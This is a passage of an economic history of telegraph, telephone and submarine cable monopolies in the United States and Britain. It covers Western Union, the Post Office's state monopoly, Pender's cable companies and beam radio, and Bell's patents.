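The method worked because a rate war hurt Western Union far more than it hurt Gould. If a newcomer takes a tenth of the traffic and forces rates down by a third, it loses a third of a small income, while the incumbent loses a tenth of its traffic and a third of the revenue on the rest. The incumbent will pay a high price to end the war, often more than the rival's lines are worth. A rate war can also lower the incumbent's share price, making it cheaper for the rival's owner to buy control.

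Gould's two companies had more than 20,000 miles of line when Western Union absorbed them in 1881, about a quarter of what Western Union had operated in the late 1870s. So a determined investor with railway connections could enter the market on a large scale. But Gould had little reason to keep competing once he owned Western Union, and customers lost the benefit of competition.

### Competition from Postal Telegraph

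The next rival, Postal Telegraph, lasted longer. John Mackay, who had made a fortune from the Comstock silver mines in Nevada, built it in the 1880s by buying and combining bankrupt telegraph companies. It had no connection to the Post Office. At various times it held between 10 and 20 percent of the market, and it replaced Western Union along the Pennsylvania Railroad.

The two companies soon stopped competing on price. Postal's former president told a federal commission in 1901 that they had reached an "understanding" on rates and rebates in about 1888. He denied that they divided up the business, but they did away with the very low rates of 10, 15 and 20 cents. For example, the charge from New York to Philadelphia fell from 30 cents in 1873 to 15 in 1883, then rose to 25 by 1908. The companies instead competed for large customers by sending their messages ahead of everyone else's. Western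 Union's managers told the Bureau of Labor that they did not use the pink slips that marked such messages, but the Bureau concluded that offices almost everywhere had used them until the investigation began.

Western Union kept most of the telegraph business throughout this period:

| Date | Measure | Western Union's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1866–67 | Messages, by the company's own count | about 78% |
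| 1869 | Wires in the United States and Canada | 80% |
| 1917 | Miles of wire in the United States | about 86% |
| 1938 | Telegraph traffic | 64% |

The 1917 figure comes from comparing Western Union's mileage in NBER's *Total Wire Mileage of Western Union Telegraph Company for United States* with a census total reported in a newspaper held by Utah Digital Newspapers. In 1938 Postal had 15 percent of the traffic, and American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), the parent of the Bell telephone companies, had about 18 percent.

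### Did costs or investors create the monopoly?

*Network Quality in the Early Telegraph Industry* (Nonnenmacher, 2006) gives a good explanation for why a single company replaced a chain of local ones. It argues that linked local monopolists had an incentive to provide worse service at a higher price than one integrated company would. The local companies tried to fix the quality problem by contract, but monitoring and enforcing the agreements cost too much.

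A simple example shows why customers pay more when two companies split a route. Suppose customers send 120 − P messages a day when the total price is P cents, and carrying a message costs nothing. A company that owns the whole route earns most by charging 60 cents, which brings in $36 from 60 messages. Now suppose two companies each own half of the route and set their own tolls. Each chooses its best toll given the other's, and both end up charging 40 cents. The customer pays 80 cents, only 40 messages go through, and the companies take in $32 between them. The total price is too high because each company, when setting its toll, ignores the business that a higher toll takes from the other. If they merge, the price falls to 60 cents and their combined profit rises to $36.

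This argument applies to companies whose lines met end to end, but it does not explain why Western Union needed to buy companies such as the United States Telegraph Company, whose lines ran alongside its own. Merging parallel lines saves money on poles, repairs and offices, but it also removes the competition that had halved rates to Buffalo.

Other historians put more weight on the choices of investors and governments. In *Western Union and the Creation of the American Corporate Order, 1845–1893* (2015), Wolff concludes that entrepreneurs deliberately created the monopoly to protect their investments, and that market logic did not require it. John likewise emphasises Sibley's railway alliances and the federal grant. They differ from Nonnenmacher partly in emphasis, because Nonnenmacher also says that companies bought patents and signed exclusive contracts to gain monopoly power.

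If the telegraph was a natural monopoly, Western Union's cost per message should have kept falling as traffic grew, or at least stayed well below its rivals' costs. Chest of Books' *Mileage Of Lines And Wires* puts the cost at 25.0 cents in the late 1870s and 25.6 cents in 1903, although traffic had nearly tripled. This is evidence against large savings from size alone, but it is not decisive, because the company had also added about 15,000 offices, many with little traffic, and there may still have been large savings on individual routes.

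Another test is whether rivals could survive once they had access to railway land. Gould's rapid expansion suggests that access was a major obstacle. Postal's history is harder to interpret because Mackay built it from failed companies, which fits the cost explanation, but its later survival was partly due to the understanding on rates. The best evidence would be a comparison of costs and prices on similar routes, some open to rivals and others closed by exclusive contracts.

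On the available evidence, network effects explain why the United States moved from local telegraph companies to national ones, but not why one company needed 80 or 90 percent of the business. Exclusive contracts and the purchase of rivals probably account for much of that share.

### The telephone and the settlement of 1879

The telephone grew out of attempts to improve the telegraph. Alexander Graham Bell was trying to send several telegrams over one wire as musical tones when he found a way to transmit speech, and he patented the telephone in 1876. His chief backer was Gardiner Hubbard, a Boston lawyer who led the campaign for a postal telegraph. Hubbard certainly hoped the telegraph experiments would get around Western Union's monopoly, and Kovarik says that this was the purpose of the telephone, but Bell seems to have come upon the telephone by accident.

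According to a well-known story, Bell's side offered Western Union the telephone patent for $100,000 and Western Union turned it down. Hochfelder notes that Hubbard's letters suggest that negotiations lasted about a year from October 1876, while the letterbooks of Western Union's leaders mention none before February 1878. Western Union set up a rival telephone service. As late as July 1879 its president, Norvin Green, insisted that Western Union own at least half of any joint company with Bell.

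Later in 1879, Western Union signed a contract that left telephones to Bell and telegraphs to Western Union. Western Union kept an income from telephones and shares in some local exchanges. Historians have usually taken the surviving documents as an admission that Bell's patents were valid, but Hochfelder points out that they also contain claims that Western Union's patent position was strong. Gould probably also contributed to the settlement. He launched the American Union in August 1879, during the negotiations, and its managers and Bell's had already discussed the value of an alliance.

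The bargain looked reasonable in 1879, because telephones were useful only over short distances. Even in 1900, 97 percent of telephone traffic was local. But engineers steadily extended the range, and in 1885 Bell founded AT&T to run long-distance lines. Bell also entered the telegraph business, and by 1909 it was leasing wires to stockbrokers for private telegraph use at the same rates as the telegraph companies. It was competing with Western Union for a profitable trade. One Western Union official told the Bureau of Labor that the company had considered giving up ordinary messages to concentrate on leased wires.

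Nonnenmacher believes that Western Union could easily have taken control of AT&T in the 1890s, but its managers preferred to pay higher dividends. In 1909 AT&T bought a controlling 30 percent of Western Union's shares, partly to get its remaining telephone interests. AT&T revived the telegraph company before government pressure forced it to sell its stake in 1913.

### The decline of the telegram

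Western Union continued to prosper for a time. Its net income reached a record $15.2 million in 1925, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. Telephone calls were still expensive. In 1919 a three-minute call from New York to Chicago cost $4.65, while a ten-word telegram cost 60 cents. By 1950 the call cost $1.50 and the telegram 75 cents, and in 1960 both cost $1.45, although the basic telegram by then allowed 15 words. By 1970 the call was less than half the price of the telegram. A caller could also say far more in three minutes and get an answer at once.

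AT&T also competed for written messages. In the early 1920s Western Union's president had refused to pay $1 million for the company's supplier of teletype machines, which print incoming messages automatically, because he did not want to go into manufacturing. AT&T bought the Teletype Corporation for $30 million in 1930. Western Union bought $10 million of equipment from Teletype that year, so it now depended on its strongest competitor for an important input. In 1931 AT&T launched a service that let businesses type messages directly to one another.

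Western Union merged with Postal in 1943, although Nonnenmacher dates the merger to 1945. Federal regulators then tried to preserve Western Union as a competitor to AT&T, but Hochfelder judges that by the 1960s it offered only token competition.

By the more-than-half rule, Western Union controlled the telegraph from 1866 until at least 1938, and the merger removed its main telegraph rival. It controlled long-distance messages for a much shorter time. In 1945, the busiest year for American telegrams, companies handled 236 million telegrams, while Bell's customers made 4.9 million toll calls a day, or nearly 1.8 billion a year. By 1970 the telegraph network carried fewer than 70 million messages a year, fewer than Western Union alone had handled in 1910.

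## The British Post Office as a state monopoly, 1870–1984

In 1868 and 1869 the British Parliament bought out the private telegraph companies and gave their business to the Post Office, which already had a monopoly on letters. The American Congress kept refusing to do the same. When the telephone arrived a few years later, the Post Office used its telegraph monopoly to control it too.

### The campaign against the companies

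Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, began campaigning for state purchase of the telegraphs in 1856. *The British State Telegraphs* (Meyer, 1907) gives the fullest account of what followed, although Meyer opposed public ownership and wanted to warn Americans against it. In 1865 the telegraph companies jointly withdrew a cheap rate of one shilling (a twentieth of a pound) for twenty words between certain large cities, and the campaign grew. By 1868 twenty words cost a shilling for up to 100 miles, 1s 6d for up to 200 miles and 2s beyond that. A message to Ireland cost at least 3s.

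Newspaper editors also resented depending on the telegraph companies, which supplied news as well as transmitting it. *The Economist* wrote in April 1868 that the press disliked the companies more than any other business in the kingdom, and that the leaders of both parties already supported a state purchase.

The government relied almost entirely on one official, Frank Scudamore of the Post Office. He reported in 1866 that many districts had no telegraph, that offices were often far from the town centre, and that the main users were people such as stockbrokers, fruit merchants and betting men. He wanted ordinary families to send messages such as "I shall not be home to dinner". He pointed to Belgium, where the state ran the telegraphs and people sent one telegram for every 37 letters, compared with one for every 121 in the United Kingdom.

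That comparison is misleading because the British wrote far more letters. Based on the message and population figures Western Union published for 1866, Britain sent about 20 telegrams per 100 people and Belgium about 25. Britain also had one telegraph office for every 13,750 people, while the state telegraphs of France and Prussia had about one for every 32,000. The complaint about prices was stronger, since the same figures imply that the average British telegram cost about 1s 9d.

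The telegraph companies objected at first. Robert Grimston, chairman of the largest, warned in *The Government and the Telegraphs* (1868) that a government department would be able to monitor everyone's messages. Their opposition faded once the government offered good terms.

### What the state paid

*The Telegraph Act, 1868* set the price for the main companies at twenty times their net profit in the year to June 1868. This was generous, since the stock market valued the largest company at no more than fourteen times its dividends. Profits that year were also unusually high, partly because the companies had cut maintenance and stopped expanding once nationalisation looked likely. But profits were growing by at least 10 percent a year, so by the time of the transfer the price was about seventeen and a half times annual profit.

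The worst mistake was over the cost of compensating the railways. British telegraph companies, like Western Union, ran most of their lines along railway land, on leases with an average of nearly 24 years left. When a lease ended, the railway could raise the rent or start its own telegraph business. The government therefore had to pay the companies for their future profits and also pay the railways for their right to compete for the same profits. Scudamore admitted that when the House of Commons approved the bill in principle, he had not known the lease terms well enough to estimate this cost.

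Few people were in a position to challenge Scudamore. Between 25 and 30 interests had petitioned against the bill, but the government came to terms with almost all of them while it was in committee, so two committee members had to do the cross-examining themselves. One of them, George Leeman, had twenty years' experience of railways and told the Commons that Scudamore's estimate was far too low.

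The Postmaster General, Lord Hartington, gave the Commons revised estimates in July 1869, which Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, preserves. Meyer's figures, converted here at his rate of five dollars to the pound, show what the state eventually spent:

| Item | Estimate, 1869 | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies | £5.7 million | £5.8 million |
| Railway companies | £0.7 million | about £2 million |
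| Rearranging and extending the lines | £0.3 million | £2.2 million by 1873 |
| Total | £6.75 million | about £10 million |

Scudamore's first estimate, in 1866, was £2.4 million. Meyer inferred the railway figure from later testimony because he found no official total. About £0.5 million of the spending on lines went on repairing what the companies had neglected.

### Why the Post Office wanted a legal monopoly

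The 1868 act allowed the Post Office to buy the telegraph companies but did not forbid new ones. Parliament added that ban in the *Telegraph Act 1869*, which gave the Postmaster General the exclusive right to transmit telegrams within the United Kingdom. Anyone who infringed this right faced a fine of up to £5 for each offence. The act exempted private wires, messages to and from other countries, and anyone the Postmaster General licensed.

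Hartington justified the monopoly by the service the Post Office would provide. It would charge a shilling for twenty words over any distance and serve 3,776 places instead of 1,882. Without a monopoly, a private company could undercut it on the profitable routes and leave it with the unprofitable ones. Suppose a telegram costs 6d to carry between two big cities and 2s to carry to a remote village, and the Post Office charges a shilling (12d) for both. A rival could charge 9d between the cities and still make a profit. The Post Office would lose the traffic that paid for the village service, and would have to raise its price or close the village office.

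This argument is still a common defence of monopoly in postal and telephone services. It shows that a uniform price is hard to maintain under competition, but a government could also have paid for the village office out of taxes and left the cities open to rivals. The uniform price also doubled the cost of some short messages within London, from 6d to 1s.

### Cheap telegrams and persistent losses

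The Post Office took over the telegraphs in February 1870, and traffic grew as fast as Scudamore had predicted. The number of telegrams rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 9.9 million in 1870–71 and 26.5 million in 1879–80. London had 95 telegraph offices in 1869 and 334 a year later.

Scudamore had expected the telegraphs' running costs to take 51 to 56 percent of revenue, but they averaged 79 percent in the ten years to 1885, 98 percent between 1892 and 1901, and slightly more than 100 percent in the five years after that. The economist Stanley Jevons, who had supported the purchase, noted in 1875 that traffic had grown by 81 percent since 1870 and costs by 110 percent. By 1906 the state had paid about £4.5 million in interest that the telegraphs' earnings had not covered.

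Meyer mostly blames politics for the telegraphs' financial troubles. They covered their interest from 1879 to 1884, despite the high purchase price. But in 1883 the Commons voted, against the government's wishes, to cut the minimum charge to 6d, and the new rate covered only twelve words. Members of Parliament also pressed for higher wages for the telegraph clerks, who could vote. The president of the clerks' association said that nearly 450 of the 670 candidates elected in 1906 had promised before the election to support an inquiry into the clerks' pay. Newspapers, which had campaigned for the purchase, received a special rate that Scudamore himself thought unprofitable.

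A private monopolist would probably have charged higher prices and kept fewer offices open. Interpolating between Meyer's annual figures suggests that the Post Office carried roughly 1.9 billion telegrams between 1870 and 1906, so the unearned interest comes to little more than a halfpenny per telegram. That excludes any return on the tax money invested after 1874. In return for this subsidy, the public could send a telegram for as little as the equivalent of about 12 cents. Western Union's average price in 1900 was 30 cents, although American messages travelled much further.

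Rural coverage also improved less than the government had promised. After 1873 the Treasury refused to open an office that was likely to lose money unless local people guaranteed its costs. Tarbolton, a Scottish village of 500 people, had a telegraph because it had got one early, while nearby Catrine, with 2,000 people, still had none in 1876. The rule controlled spending, but a commercial company could have imposed it just as easily, and Western Union had a similar one.

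### How the telephone became a telegraph

The telephone reached Britain in 1877 and threatened the telegraph business, which the state had just bought at great expense. Two companies, one with Bell's patents and the other with Thomas Edison's, opened exchanges in 1879 and merged the next year. The Post Office sued the Edison company for infringing its monopoly.

The case depended on the 1869 act's definition of a telegraph, which included any apparatus for sending messages "by means of electric signals". The companies argued that Parliament could not have meant a device that nobody had yet invented. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported them. In an affidavit catalogued as *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, he said that neither Bell's nor Edison's telephone could correctly be called a telegraph.

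On 20 December 1880 the court ruled for the Post Office in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*. Mr Justice Stephen accepted that Parliament had not had telephones in mind. But Parliament had used "language embracing future discoveries" about sending information by electricity, and he thought it would be absurd for a company's powers and duties to depend on the kind of instrument it used. The companies had also likened the telephone to a speaking tube, and Stephen answered that sound in a tube takes longer to arrive the further it travels, while a telephone call does not. The Spectator's *The Exchequer Division of the Supreme Court decided on Monday* (1880) reported his view that the act would cover even electrical signalling without wires, if that ever became possible.

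After the ruling, telephone companies needed the Post Office's permission to operate, even though they did not need its wires or offices. Western Union had no such protection and had to settle with Bell over patents.

### Licences and the ten percent royalty

The Post Office could not take over the telephone because the companies still held the patents. In January 1881 it gave the merged company a 31-year licence. According to BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008), the early licences confined each service to within four or five miles of a town centre. The Post Office dropped this limit in 1884, which made long-distance calls possible.

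Licensed companies also had to pay a royalty, which the Postmaster General described in Hansard (1911) as 10 percent of the gross revenue from their exchanges. Because the royalty was charged on revenue rather than profit, a company that took in £100 and spent £80 before the royalty would owe £10, half its profit. The Post Office counted the royalties as telegraph income and received about £1.7 million from them between 1892 and 1906. Without that money the telegraphs would have lost about £2 million before interest, so telephone users were helping to pay for cheap telegrams.

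Meanwhile, the private telephone companies formed a monopoly. One London company, the Globe, offered telephones for £10 a year, half the established price, and its larger competitor bought it in 1884. In 1889, shortly before the main patents expired, the leading companies combined as the National Telephone Company. By 1894 its only serious rival was the Post Office, which actively competed with it only in Newcastle and Cardiff.

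In 1892 Parliament rejected a proposal to nationalise the telephone by 205 votes to 147. According to EBSCO, many opponents objected mainly to the cost of buying the company before its licence ran out. The Post Office bought only the trunk lines between towns, taking them over in 1896–97. Any company that wanted to offer long-distance calls then depended on the state for these lines, which made them a bottleneck input.

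An act of 1899 let towns run their own telephone services. Of 1,334 local authorities, 60 seriously considered the idea and six opened a service. Most of the six had underestimated the cost and charged too little, and they faced a rich competitor, the National Telephone Company. By 1913, five had sold their services to the National or the state. Only Hull's survived, and the city owned it until 2007.

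The National's licence expired on 31 December 1911, and its network passed to the Post Office that night. Arbitrators later set the price at about £12.5 million. By the more-than-half rule, the state controlled the telegraph from 1870 but the telephone network only from 1912, although it had decided who could enter the telephone business for the previous 31 years.

### Fewer telephones than in America

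By 1914 the United States had nearly ten telephones for every 100 people and Britain had fewer than two. State operation cannot explain much of this gap, because a private company, the National Telephone Company, ran most British telephones until 1912. The royalty that telephone companies paid to the Post Office and the early limits on the area they could serve probably held the industry back, as did local authorities that refused permission for underground wires. The National also had little reason to invest towards the end of its licence, unless it expected the state to pay full value for new equipment. Britain had short distances, frequent post and sixpenny telegrams, so people may have needed telephones less. American companies also competed hard once Bell's patents expired.

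The gap was still wide after sixty years of state operation. In the early 1970s about four in ten British households had a telephone, compared with nine in ten in the United States. Americans were richer, but the Post Office also had to compete with other public services for money to invest, and people often waited months for a line. Even so, Janson and Yoo (2013) note in *The Wires Go to War* that governments generally ran the telephones in every major country except the United States, and that the American government took over the network there for a year in 1918.

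### Opening the market, 1981–1991

In 1981 Parliament transferred telecommunications from the Post Office to a new public corporation, British Telecommunications (BT). The government could now license competitors, and in 1982 it licensed Mercury. One of Mercury's founders was Cable & Wireless, which descended from Britain's overseas cable companies. Mercury laid optical fibre along railway tracks, where telegraph companies had once strung their wires. In 1983 the government promised not to license another national fixed network for seven years, to give Mercury time to establish itself.

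The Telecommunications Act of 1984 ended BT's exclusive privilege and repealed almost all of the *Telegraph Act 1868*. That November the government sold just over half of BT to private investors. It kept the company whole but created a regulator, Oftel, and capped annual increases in the average price of BT's main services at inflation minus three percentage points.

Mercury had barely started trading, so privatisation left BT with nearly the whole market outside Hull. Most calls by Mercury's customers had to finish on BT's lines, and when the two companies could not agree on terms for interconnection, Oftel imposed them in 1985. Mercury then won customers mainly among businesses that made many long-distance calls. In 1991, when the government ended the two-firm policy and invited other applicants, BT still had more than nine-tenths of the market by revenue. It kept more than half throughout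 the 1990s, long after its legal monopoly had ended. Its strongest advantage was the wire into almost every home, which would have been expensive for a new company to duplicate.

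## Britain's submarine cable network, 1870–1929

As the Post Office took over Britain's inland telegraphs, the Manchester cotton merchant John Pender assembled a private group of companies that soon owned most of the undersea cables between Britain and its empire. The group kept its lead for more than fifty years, partly because rivals struggled to make, lay or land their own cables. Short-wave radio ended that lead in the late 1920s, and the British government then helped put cables and radio under one owner.

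### How Pender built the network

The first lasting undersea cable crossed the English Channel in 1851, but longer ones kept failing. A cable laid across the Atlantic in 1858 worked for only about three weeks. In April 1864 the Gutta Percha Company, which made the insulated core of the early cables, merged with the cable-makers Glass, Elliot and Co. (Science Museum Group, *Gutta Percha Company*). The new business, the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company (Telcon), could both make and lay a complete cable. In 1866 it completed the first lasting Atlantic cable. *The Transatlantic Telegraphs and the Class of 1866* (Müller, 2010) argues that the people behind that project, including Pender, went on to control submarine telegraphy worldwide.

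Between 1868 and 1870 Pender founded a separate company for each stretch of the route to India, so that the failure of one cable would not ruin the other companies. He raised £1.2 million without difficulty (Headrick and Griset, *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, 2001). It probably helped that the state was about to pay the owners of the inland telegraphs several million pounds. In 1872 Pender combined these companies as the Eastern Telegraph Company. Sister companies ran cables to China, Australia, South America and Africa. According to Grace's Guide, Pender came to preside over companies with nearly £15 million of capital and more than 73,000 nautical miles of cable.

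The main alternative route to India was a land line through Russia and Persia. The Eastern Telegraph Company and the owners of that line pooled their revenue in a "joint purse" and divided it, so neither gained much by undercutting the other.

### Britain's share of the world's cables

Most of the world's cable length was British until the First World War, though estimates of the share differ:

| Date | What the figure covers | British share |
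|---|---|---|
| About 1891 | All cables, by length | at most 76% |
| 1892 | All cables, by length | about 67% |
| Until 1914 | British and British-owned cables | about 80% |
| 1923 | Cables of British firms only | 42.7% |

*The Submarine Telegraphs of the World*, an article of about 1891, counted 120,070 nautical miles of cable. Private companies owned 90 percent of it. British companies owned at most 73 percent of the total, after subtracting the Danish, American and French companies the article lists, so its description of the private companies as "nearly all British" is an overstatement. The governments of Britain and its empire owned another 3 percent. Pender's two largest companies together owned 29 percent. Denmark's Great Northern company owned 5 percent, the French government less than 3 percent and the German government just over 1 percent.

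The 80 percent figure comes from the historian Jorma Ahvenainen, who included cables the British owned through foreign companies. One example is the cable from San Francisco to Manila and Shanghai. It belonged to an American company, but in 1921 two of Pender's former companies held about half the shares and the Danish Great Northern another quarter. The 1923 figure, from ZME Science (2010), leaves out government-owned cables. These made up about a tenth of British mileage in 1929, so adding them would bring the British share in 1923 to roughly 48 percent.

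### Gutta-percha, factories and ships

Seawater conducts electricity, so a bare wire on the seabed would lose its current. Cable-makers needed an insulator that lasted for decades under water, and for most of this period the only good one was gutta-percha, the latex of a tree that grows in Malaya, Sumatra and Borneo. The latex softens when heated, so a machine can press it around a copper wire, and it hardens as it cools.

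Gutta-percha was a bottleneck input, much as advanced chips are for AI developers. Foreigners could buy the raw latex, though much of the trade passed through the British port of Singapore. The German engineer Werner Siemens had built a press for coating wire by 1846, so the basic technique was not a British secret. Making thousands of miles of flawless cable and laying it in deep water was much harder. Telcon made two-thirds of the cable laid in the nineteenth century. According to Grace's Guide's *India Rubber, Gutta Percha and Telegraph Works Co*, the second British maker, known as Silvertown, had four ships and laid cables for clients including the French government. France was therefore buying cables from Britain even though it wanted to compete with British companies.

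Cables also needed an average of about one repair voyage a year for every 500 nautical miles, or five a year for a typical Atlantic cable. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable ships.

Britain's rivals became less short of cable factories and ships well before British dominance ended. Headrick and Griset judge that Germany could fully compete in making cables and cable ships by the end of the nineteenth century. In the early twentieth century, *Engineering Wonders of the World* reported that France, Germany and Italy all had cable works and ships. Telcon's share of new cable fell to just under half after 1900. The shortage can therefore explain why the rivals started late, but not why they were still behind in 1914.

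### Landing rights and price wars

Companies needed a government's permission to bring a cable ashore. Many governments gave the first company exclusive landing rights, because nobody would otherwise risk money on the route. Headrick and Griset explain that cable companies used these rights, along with cartels, to keep out competitors whose newer technology could make the companies' expensive cables obsolete.

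Britain's colonies and islands gave it landing places on most of the main cable routes. When German interests wanted a route through the Azores, Portuguese islands in the mid-Atlantic, the British government refused a permission they needed, citing an 1888 agreement that all Anglo-German traffic would use jointly owned cables. Headrick and Griset conclude that the real reason was to stop the islands from becoming a rival hub for Atlantic traffic.

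American companies had more trouble in Asia than in the Atlantic. According to a 1929 review published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Pender's old companies and their associates held exclusive rights in China until the end of 1930, and one of them had acquired rights in the Philippines from Spain shortly before the United States took the islands. These rights probably explain why the American cable to Manila and Shanghai had so many British and Danish shareholders.

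French companies suffered most from price wars. A 2,500-mile cable cost about £500,000 to make and lay, or about £200 a mile, and a company had to spend nearly all of it before sending the first message. An established company with large reserves could cut its prices close to running costs and wait for the newcomer to run out of money. When a French company opened a line competing with the Anglo-American Telegraph Company, which owned the 1866 cable, the Anglo-American cut its rates by 50 percent and then by 84 percent. The French company came close to bankruptcy, gave up its hopes of a second cable and joined the Anglo-American's cartel as a dependent.

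The same tactic failed against John Mackay, who also funded Postal Telegraph. His Commercial Cable Company laid two Atlantic cables in the mid-1880s and survived a price war in which rates fell by half or more. It had half of the traffic by 1887, when the two sides agreed to fix prices. If control means carrying more than half of the traffic, the Anglo-American cartel controlled the North Atlantic for only about twenty years. Pender's companies controlled the routes to the east for much longer.

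### What control gave the British state

Before the 1920s a telegram crossing the world had to pass through intermediate stations. A message from London to Bombay passed through eight, including Gibraltar, Malta and Aden, and one to Australia passed through thirteen. Operators at these stations could read, delay or stop a message. Commercial users such as the news agency Reuters accepted this in peacetime, but foreign governments were uneasy. *The Neutral Use of Cables*, in *Scientific American Supplement*, warned that countries at war could cut or censor cables, and described the growth of English control as a consistent British policy.

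British officials had a similar fear about cables that landed on foreign soil, as the route to India did in Portugal. In 1902 the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand completed a cable across the Pacific, which gave the empire a telegraph route around the world entirely in British hands. The Pacific Cable Board, which ran it for the four governments, lost money every year until 1915.

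The Pacific cable was also the first competition Pender's companies had faced within the empire. Glover reports in *The Evolution of Cable & Wireless* that they cut their rate between Australia and Canada from 4s 9d a word to 3s before the new cable opened at 2s 4d. The British government had weakened a British monopoly to make the network more secure.

The network proved its military value in August 1914. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *Submarine communications cable* (2020), Britain's first act after declaring war on Germany was to send the cable ship *Alert* to cut the five cables that linked Germany with France, Spain and the Azores, and through them with North America. Germany then relied heavily on radio, which Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, could intercept. It also used neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In 1917 Room 40 read the Zimmermann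 telegram, which had travelled by such a route and offered Mexico an alliance with Germany against the United States. During the war Britain and its allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable. One of the Atlantic lines went to Halifax in Canada and another to Brest in France, according to the encyclopaedia article *Submarine cable telegraphy*.

Germany had tried for years to avoid this dependence. By the early 1900s a German company, in alliance with Mackay's, had built a cable to New York by way of the Azores. But owning the cable did not protect it in war, because ships could cut it in the English Channel as easily as any other. After 1914 rival governments put more effort into radio, which did not need a line on the seabed. The American navy built or took over powerful radio stations during the war and later handed most of their commercial traffic to private companies.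 In 1921 Congress also gave the president power to refuse foreign or American companies permission to land cables.

### Beam radio takes the traffic, 1926–1928

Early long-distance radio needed huge, costly transmitters. In the 1920s engineers at Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company found that short waves could reach the other side of the world with much less power if an aerial concentrated them into a narrow beam. The company built beam stations for the Post Office, which ran the British end. Services opened to Canada in October 1926, to Australia in April 1927, and to South Africa and India by September 1927.

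Beam wireless was fast and cheap. The contract for the Australian service required 100 words a minute, and 200 soon became common, The Spectator (1927) reported. An ordinary telegram to Australia cost 20 pence a word by beam, according to the Sun (Auckland)'s *Beam Wireless* (1927). The cable rate had recently fallen from 36 pence to 24. Senders who could accept a delay paid as little as 5 or 6 pence by beam.

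Glover reports that within six months the beam took 65 percent of the private messages of two of the main cable companies. In March 1928 a manager at Amalgamated Wireless claimed in the Auckland Star's *Cheapness of Beam* (1928) that the beam already carried more than half of all telegraph business between Britain and Australia, though his company ran the Australian end and he had an interest in saying so. That July, the Spectator (1928) wrote that the cable companies still carried much more traffic than radio where the two competed. These claims can all be true if the beam did best on the Australian route and with private messages. If so, Pender's group lost its majority on that route within a year, after holding it for more than fifty years.

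The clearest evidence is from the state-owned Pacific cable, which the government's own radio service was ruining. Its receipts fell by £80,900 in 1927–28, just after the Pacific Cable Board had finished laying a second line beside the first, at a cost of £2.72 million. The government's beam radio stations had cost £240,000, according to the Earl of Plymouth, who spoke for the government in a Lords debate (Hansard, 1928).

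Cutting cable prices would not have brought the traffic back. The Sun (Auckland)'s *Grabbed Beam Radio* (1929) reported that John Denison-Pender, a member of the founder's family, told shareholders the government would respond by cutting beam radio rates further. The government's advisers agreed that the beam could always undercut the cables and still make a good profit.

### The merger of 1929

At the end of 1927 the cable group asked the government for help and threatened to close, sell its cables and share out its large reserves among its shareholders. The threat was credible because the shareholders had little reason to let a declining business use up the reserves.

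Governments from across the empire discussed the problem at a conference in London in 1928. The New Zealand House of Representatives' *Imperial Wireless and Cables Conference, 1928. Summary of Report* (1928) sets out the five options they considered. The conference rejected doing nothing because a foreign buyer might acquire the cables, and it assumed that no government would agree to subsidies. A guaranteed minimum revenue would probably have cost taxpayers money before long. Pooling the earnings of cables and radio would have saved less than a merger, so the conference recommended a merger.

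Britain had a reason to keep the cables working. Radio signals faded, sometimes for long periods, and anyone with a suitable receiver could pick them up. Cables were more reliable and much harder to tap, which mattered to the armed forces and to businesses with urgent or secret messages.

Under the scheme, one holding company took control of the cable companies and Marconi's company, and a second company ran all their communication services. The second company also bought the governments' cables and leased the Post Office's beam service for 25 years, at £250,000 a year plus a single payment of £60,000. It could keep £1,865,000 of net revenue a year. If it earned £1 million more than that, the British government would receive 12 percent of the extra and the company would keep half of the rest. The other half would go mainly towards lower rates. Rates could not rise without the consent of a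 committee representing the governments, and the governments could take over the whole system in wartime.

The Pacific cable's two lines had cost £4.72 million to build, according to figures an MP gave in Hansard (1928). The new company paid £517,000 for them and took over £1.23 million of debt, a total of about 37 percent of the original cost.

The opposition Labour Party fought the bill that authorised the sales. Its leader, Ramsay MacDonald, said in Hansard's *Imperial Telegraphs Bill* that the government was sacrificing public utility to private gain. In the Lords, Lord Parmoor thought nobody could yet value a technology that had been in service for barely two years. He added that the owners of a private company were supposed to bear the loss when a competitor beat them. That is a strong argument against sparing the cable shareholders a loss, but a weaker one against keeping the cables,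 because the governments wanted a secret and reliable route even if it no longer made a profit.

The merger created Cables & Wireless Ltd and Imperial & International Communications Ltd on 8 April 1929. By September they had taken over the Post Office's beam service, so the cables and the technology that had broken their monopoly now belonged to the same business. Headrick and Griset report that the Depression and competition from short-wave radio still almost bankrupted the cable companies in the 1930s. In 1935 the newspaper report *Cables and Radio* described an Australian press delegation attacking the holding company's £52 million of capital and asking for lower rates.

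## Bell's telephone patents and the competition that followed, 1876–1907

Alexander Graham Bell's two telephone patents gave his company control of the whole American telephone business until they expired in 1893 and 1894. By 1907, independent companies owned almost half of the country's telephones. Bell's company lost its monopoly because its legal right ran out while the technology stayed much the same, whereas Britain's cable companies lost their traffic to a new technology.

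### What the patents covered

The first patent, issued on 7 March 1876, covered a way of sending sound by electricity. Bell used a continuous current whose strength rose and fell with the vibrations of the air. Earlier experimenters had used sound to switch a current on and off, which reproduced the pitch of a note but not the other features of speech. The second patent, issued on 30 January 1877, covered the receiver. Each ran for 17 years.

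The first patent's value depended on its claims, the formal statements of what an inventor owns. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) describes a quarrel between Bell and his own lawyer, Chauncey Smith, just before the first trial in January 1879. Bell wanted to rely on the first four claims, which described ways of producing the varying current. Smith preferred the fifth, which covered the use of that current for "transmitting vocal or other sounds". Smith prevailed, which surprised the other side because they had prepared to prove that the current itself was already known.

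American judges at the time gave broader patent protection to a "pioneer" who had opened a new field than to someone who had improved an existing device, and they treated Bell as a pioneer. In *American Bell Telephone Co. v. Dolbear* (1883), which the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions* summarises, the defendant admitted that Bell had developed the first telephone but argued that his own worked differently. He lost, and so did the other companies whose appeals reached the Supreme Court.

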